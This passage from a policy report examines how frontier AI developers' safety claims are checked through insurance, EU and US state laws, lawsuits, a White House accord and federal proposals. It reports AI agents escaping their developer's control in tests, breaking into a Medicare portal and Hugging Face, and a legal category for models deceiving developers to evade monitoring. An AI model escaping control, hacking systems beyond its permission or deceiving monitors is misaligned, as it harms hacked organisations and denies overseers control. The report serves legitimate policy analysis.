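| Munich Re | Errors by AI models, including failure to reach an agreed level of performance | $50 million |
| AIUC | Liability for AI agents | $50 million |
| Armilla | False or inaccurate output, poor performance and some breaches of regulation | $25 million |
| AXA XL | Some losses from a company's own generative AI model, as an addition to a cyber policy | Not given |
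| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake (a faked image, voice or video) | Not given |

Gaps in coverage matter as much as the limits. AXA XL's addition doesn't cover companies that only use a third-party service such as ChatGPT, so it probably wouldn't cover the bank. If criminals fake the chief executive's voice to persuade a clerk to transfer money, Coalition's addition would pay for the response to the fraud, but the bank might need a separate crime policy to recover the money.

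Munich Re's performance policy uses evidence most directly. The insurer and the client agree on a measure that both can check, such as the error rate of a model that screens mortgage applications, and the policy pays if the model does worse than agreed. Nobody has such a measure for the developer's claim of "no substantial help with a serious cyberattack", so this kind of policy can't easily be extended to cover it.

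AI developers need far larger insurance policies than anyone sells. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

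OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can help a developer set money aside, but the developer is still judging its own risk. A policy from an outside insurer at least shows that somebody else examined the developer and was willing to lose money if the examination was wrong. This evidence is stronger when the policy's limit is higher, because an insurer that stands to lose $2 billion will study a developer more closely than one that stands to lose $50 million.

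### Will insurers force developers to provide better evidence?

Insurers have raised safety standards before. American fire insurers founded the body that still writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash tests influenced car design. The insurer Beazley already asks about AI governance as a condition of cover. Insurers that write specialist AI policies often run simulations first to see how frequently a model makes mistakes.

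The best evidence that insurers can judge a rare catastrophe comes from nuclear power. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that American insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992, regulators reviewed actual incidents, and the insurers' figure turned out to be closer. The insurers' joint association also inspects each site and charges riskier ones more.

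Nuclear insurers have several advantages, however. There are only about a hundred American reactors, and they stay in one place and change slowly. One association insures them all, so an operator can't switch to a less demanding insurer.

Cyber insurance is a closer match for AI, and its record is worse. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff found that most insurers instead relied on questionnaires and set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore saw little or no difference in its premium. Insurers competing for a growing market did not want to pay for thorough inspections that a rival would skip. They also sometimes avoided collecting details of incidents, because people suing their customers might obtain the records.

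According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, cyber insurers' caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard. That measure is simple to ask for and fairly simple to check, whereas a requirement to stop models from hiding their intentions would be hard to set and hard to check.

Trout replies that cyber insurers priced the risk well overall. Even in 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, they paid out only 32% of premiums. He attributes the sharp rise in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff see the surge in ransomware as proof of how little insurers understood. Neither reading helps much with assurance, because insurers can make money on average without knowing which customers are careful. Trout accepts that the overall figures are little evidence of whether insurers know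 this. He adds that even crude prices would make it more expensive for developers to deploy AI widely, which might slow a reckless developer, but these prices would slow a careful one just as much.

Insurers' influence over developers also depends on liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are legally liable for it. A developer that can't be held liable has no reason to buy liability insurance or satisfy an underwriter.

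Insurance could also discourage honesty. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny executives cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the new industry accord. That might push executives to fix problems quickly, but it might also discourage them from having problems written down, which would deprive auditors of some of their best evidence.

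Insurers are therefore most likely to improve the evidence about products like the bank's customer-service agent, where a loss would fit within a $50 million policy and a tester can measure some of the failures. They have much less reason to investigate a developer's catastrophic risks, because they can exclude those risks or cap what they pay. Trout expects insurers to stop offering policies above roughly $500 million of cover, so he proposes that governments require the leading developers to carry around $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes, and forbid them to use captives. Ideally, he says, the developers would form a shared insurer, which would have the money and the motive to inspect them all. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports directly. They disagree with Trout about how useful insurers can be, but all three expect developers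 to face too little pressure unless a government acts first.

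## What do governments require developers to show?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to provide some evidence about safety, whether or not a customer or insurer asks for it. The bank directly gains fairly little from these laws, because they deal mainly with catastrophes and much of the evidence goes only to officials. But the laws make it riskier for a developer to break its published promises or misdescribe what it does.

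| Law | Models and developers covered | What the developer must show | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Tests, risk assessments and security measures, mostly to the regulator | The European Commission, and outside evaluators under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
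| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework and a report on each new model | No outside checker, but the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | A state office, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
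| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An auditor that the developer hires, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

"Operations" are the individual calculations a computer does during training.

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with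 the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a developer sends its safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. Before it puts a model on the market, it also sends a report justifying the claim that the risks are acceptable. The report is close to a safety case. The developer proposes its own criteria for "acceptable", which the regulator can challenge.

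The Code expects independent outsiders to evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable, since only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. However, a developer may also fail to find a qualified evaluator because it offers poor terms, such as only four days for the work and a strict confidentiality agreement.

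The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or make the developer withdraw it from the market. Giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request is a separate offence with the same maximum fine. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

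The Act's main weakness is that it covers only models on the European market. A model that a company uses purely for internal work can fall outside it, and internal systems caused several of the incidents of 2026.

### Three states with one template

The American laws follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, which capabilities trigger safeguards, how it uses outsiders to assess those risks and safeguards, and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can meet this requirement by stating that none did.

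SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't request these summaries.

The developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise like Anthropic's old pledge to pause would therefore bind a company only until it revised its framework.

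SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents is also less demanding than it looks. A developer has 15 days after it discovers a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in roughly four weeks after its security team recorded it, but the break-in may not have counted as a critical incident under SB 53. Three of the four categories require death, injury or a disaster to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer has to report a qualifying incident only to the authorities, and SB 53 does not oblige it to warn an organisation hacked by its model.

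An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators weakened an earlier draft of the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

New York copied most of this and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois did the same, but allows only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A developer that operates in all three states will presumably work to the shortest deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses how closely Illinois followed the other two states. That description fits the frontier laws better than the emerging patchwork of state laws described by Levi, Ridgway and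 colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the frontier laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois' main addition is an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. These requirements address some of evaluators' complaints about voluntary arrangements.

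But a developer with an undemanding framework can pass, as with any compliance review. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor who knows that a state attorney general may read the report has more to fear from writing a false one than a consultant does. How much more depends on whether anyone rechecks the work.

### How a safety claim becomes a legal risk

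SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. New York has a similar ban, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

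Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack its filters before every major release. It skips this step once because it is in a hurry, then writes in the system card that it followed the framework. It has now broken the law twice, first by failing to do what it promised and then by claiming that it had. The most it could pay is $2 million, which is very little for a large developer. A court finding that it lied about safety would probably do more damage, because customers, insurers and shareholders could all use the finding against it.

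The ban is narrow because of how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight".

The developer told the bank that its model gives no substantial help with a serious cyberattack. That claim could be false and still fall outside the first ban, because a criminal who uses the model as an assistant directs the attack himself. The attorney general would have a stronger case if the framework promised specific cyber safeguards and the developer falsely claimed to have applied them.

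A statement made in good faith escapes the ban if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. If OpenAI had announced in July 2026 that none of its agents had broken into a government website, it would have been wrong, but its security team had not yet found the Medicare breach. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to make the statement without first searching the records. The exception gives less protection to a company that avoids looking for problems than to one that makes an honest mistake.

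SB 53 requires no audits, so the attorney general needs other ways to discover a false statement. Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full versions for five years. Employees can also report violations. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents from retaliation when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection doesn't cover going to outside evaluators, so an employee in the position of the OpenAI staff who say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators would need protection elsewhere.

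A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies will say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, because silence is safer than a statement that somebody may later call misleading. The worry is fair and matters for assurance, because some of the most useful admissions have been voluntary. The law limits the damage by requiring the framework and the model reports, but it can't make anyone write them candidly, and lawyers will probably remove sentences where a developer admits it is unsure.

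### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of repeatedly assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped and failing to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that the company obstructed the state's investigation by supplying mainly public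 material and redacted messages.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that agents had escaped the company's control in tests more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this is the company's own count and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

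The caption of the complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. These laws suit the allegations better than SB 53 because the state doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It can argue that ordinary statements about sandboxes and monitoring misled people.

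The older law also penalizes violations on a different scale. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to how the company tests its models. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order could matter more than the fines.

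Other states are using the same kind of law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands information from OpenAI in an investigation under Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices. City & State PA (2026) reported that a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Florida's suit over harm to ChatGPT users rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI falsely assured them the product was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

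If California wins on its first claim, a developer's blog post about its test environment will carry much the same legal risk as an advertisement. Relying parties would benefit even if they never sue, because someone who can demand documents would have a reason to compare the post with what happened. But a lawsuit usually examines conduct long after the event, and this one gave nobody any assurance in June, when the agent was inside the Medicare portal.

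### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company training and deploying frontier models is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
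2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's design is sensible and roughly matches how banks and listed companies already work, but it has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. It does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

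Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, which CNA listed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

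The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may sign a contract with an auditor before the audit criteria are settled. The audit could still work, since the two can agree on criteria in January, but the company would be negotiating them with a firm it has just hired. It is also unclear how much new work the deadline will bring. ITPro reported that when OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators in November, it said their work also supported its commitments under the accord.

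The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but a developer that publicly claims to keep it takes on some legal risk. If the developer falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, a state attorney general could treat the announcement as deceptive, like any other false claim to customers.

### Four plans for a federal law

Congress has not settled on a federal law. Reuters reported in mid-November that legislators were still debating one, and that some were proposing a bill to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The plans below differ most on who can reject a model.

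Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released the *Great American AI Act* as a discussion draft in June 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the draft with plans that Anthropic and OpenAI published at about the same time. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so it has a stake in the comparison. The fourth plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

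| Plan | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, the federal testing centre, sets safety outcomes | Private verifiers with a licence from CAISI | A court, at the request of the federal attorney general or those of participating states |
| Anthropic | CAISI sets safety outcomes | Qualified independent evaluators, with licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | The government |
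| OpenAI | CAISI sets only the method of the audit | An auditor that the developer hires | The developer; the government only advises |
| ARI | A federal regulator sets minimum standards | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Senior officials for 72 hours, and then a court |

An outcome standard might require that a specialist team be unable to get past a developer's filters within six weeks, while a method standard might require that such a team spend six weeks trying. If the team succeeds on the third day, the developer fails the first standard but could meet the second by reporting the result accurately. OpenAI's plan would therefore give outsiders better evidence without anyone having decided what counts as safe enough.

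ARI's plan is the most detailed. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test the models, and a standing group of examiners would inspect how each company works, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch problems the other misses. For example, testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, and examiners could find that the company never ran a test it had promised.

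Private verifiers would start work only after an official certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, the developer would choose one verifier, which would work alongside the government's examiners. Later, the developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign a second. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. The government itself would always decide whether a developer's framework is good enough.

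Under its emergency power, an order to halt training or recall a model would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such an order is useful only if officials know that something is wrong. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only afterwards, so the government could not have stopped it in time without much better monitoring inside the company.

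ARI also claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers face a federal veto without a published standard or the right to appeal in court that the plan would give them. That is a good reason to define the power in writing, even for people who want the government to use it less.

### Government examiners, licensed firms or the companies themselves

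ARI argues that government examiners are needed because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Examiners can also have legal powers that contractors lack, and they don't need the developer's goodwill to return. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and it seems better for officials to answer it than for a firm that sells audits.

It would be hard to hire enough qualified examiners to follow several fast-moving companies at once, and ARI accepts that they probably couldn't keep up with the volume of work indefinitely. Examiners would also answer to politicians, who may want to help a national champion or hurt a company that has criticized them.

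Supporters of licensed private verifiers say that government can't keep up with the technology, but can set goals and let competing specialists test whether developers meet them. Fathom wants these checks to be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic. For ordinary harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary scheme that rewards developers with clearer legal protection and easier access to insurance. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage.

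That defence is the most dangerous part of the idea, because it rewards a developer for finding a lenient certifier. ARI rejects any immunity for developers and would give verifiers limited protection only while government examiners were checking the same things. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one.

Either approach needs competent auditors. In a 2025 roadmap, the UK government proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who assure AI systems, describe the skills they need and set out what information companies should give them. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, but considered formal accreditation premature while there was no agreement on what good assurance work looks like. California's AB 1405 takes a smaller step with its register of AI auditors.

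Building a profession first avoids giving official approval to bad audits. But the roadmap doesn't require any developer to give the new professionals access, and British assurance firms had already complained about poor access. Accountants became a powerful profession partly because the law required companies to hire them. Illinois is creating that kind of demand before enough auditors are ready, which risks weak audits in 2028 but gives firms a reason to train people now.

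The best argument for self-policing is speed. Under the accord, companies are to have auditors three months after signing, while Illinois' audits begin about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Detailed technical rules could also be out of date before they take effect. The National Law Review's analysis suggests a compromise in which the law requires effective controls and independent testing but leaves the technical details to developers and evaluators.

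Speed matters less if the developer can abandon the commitment after a bad result. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March 2027 that an important filter doesn't work, and that fixing it would delay a release. Under the accord, the board committee should have it fixed. If the committee lets the release go ahead anyway, the accord gives no official the power to intervene, and the auditor's contract may bar it from telling the bank. A state attorney general could act only if the developer had broken some other law, most likely by telling its customers that the filter worked.
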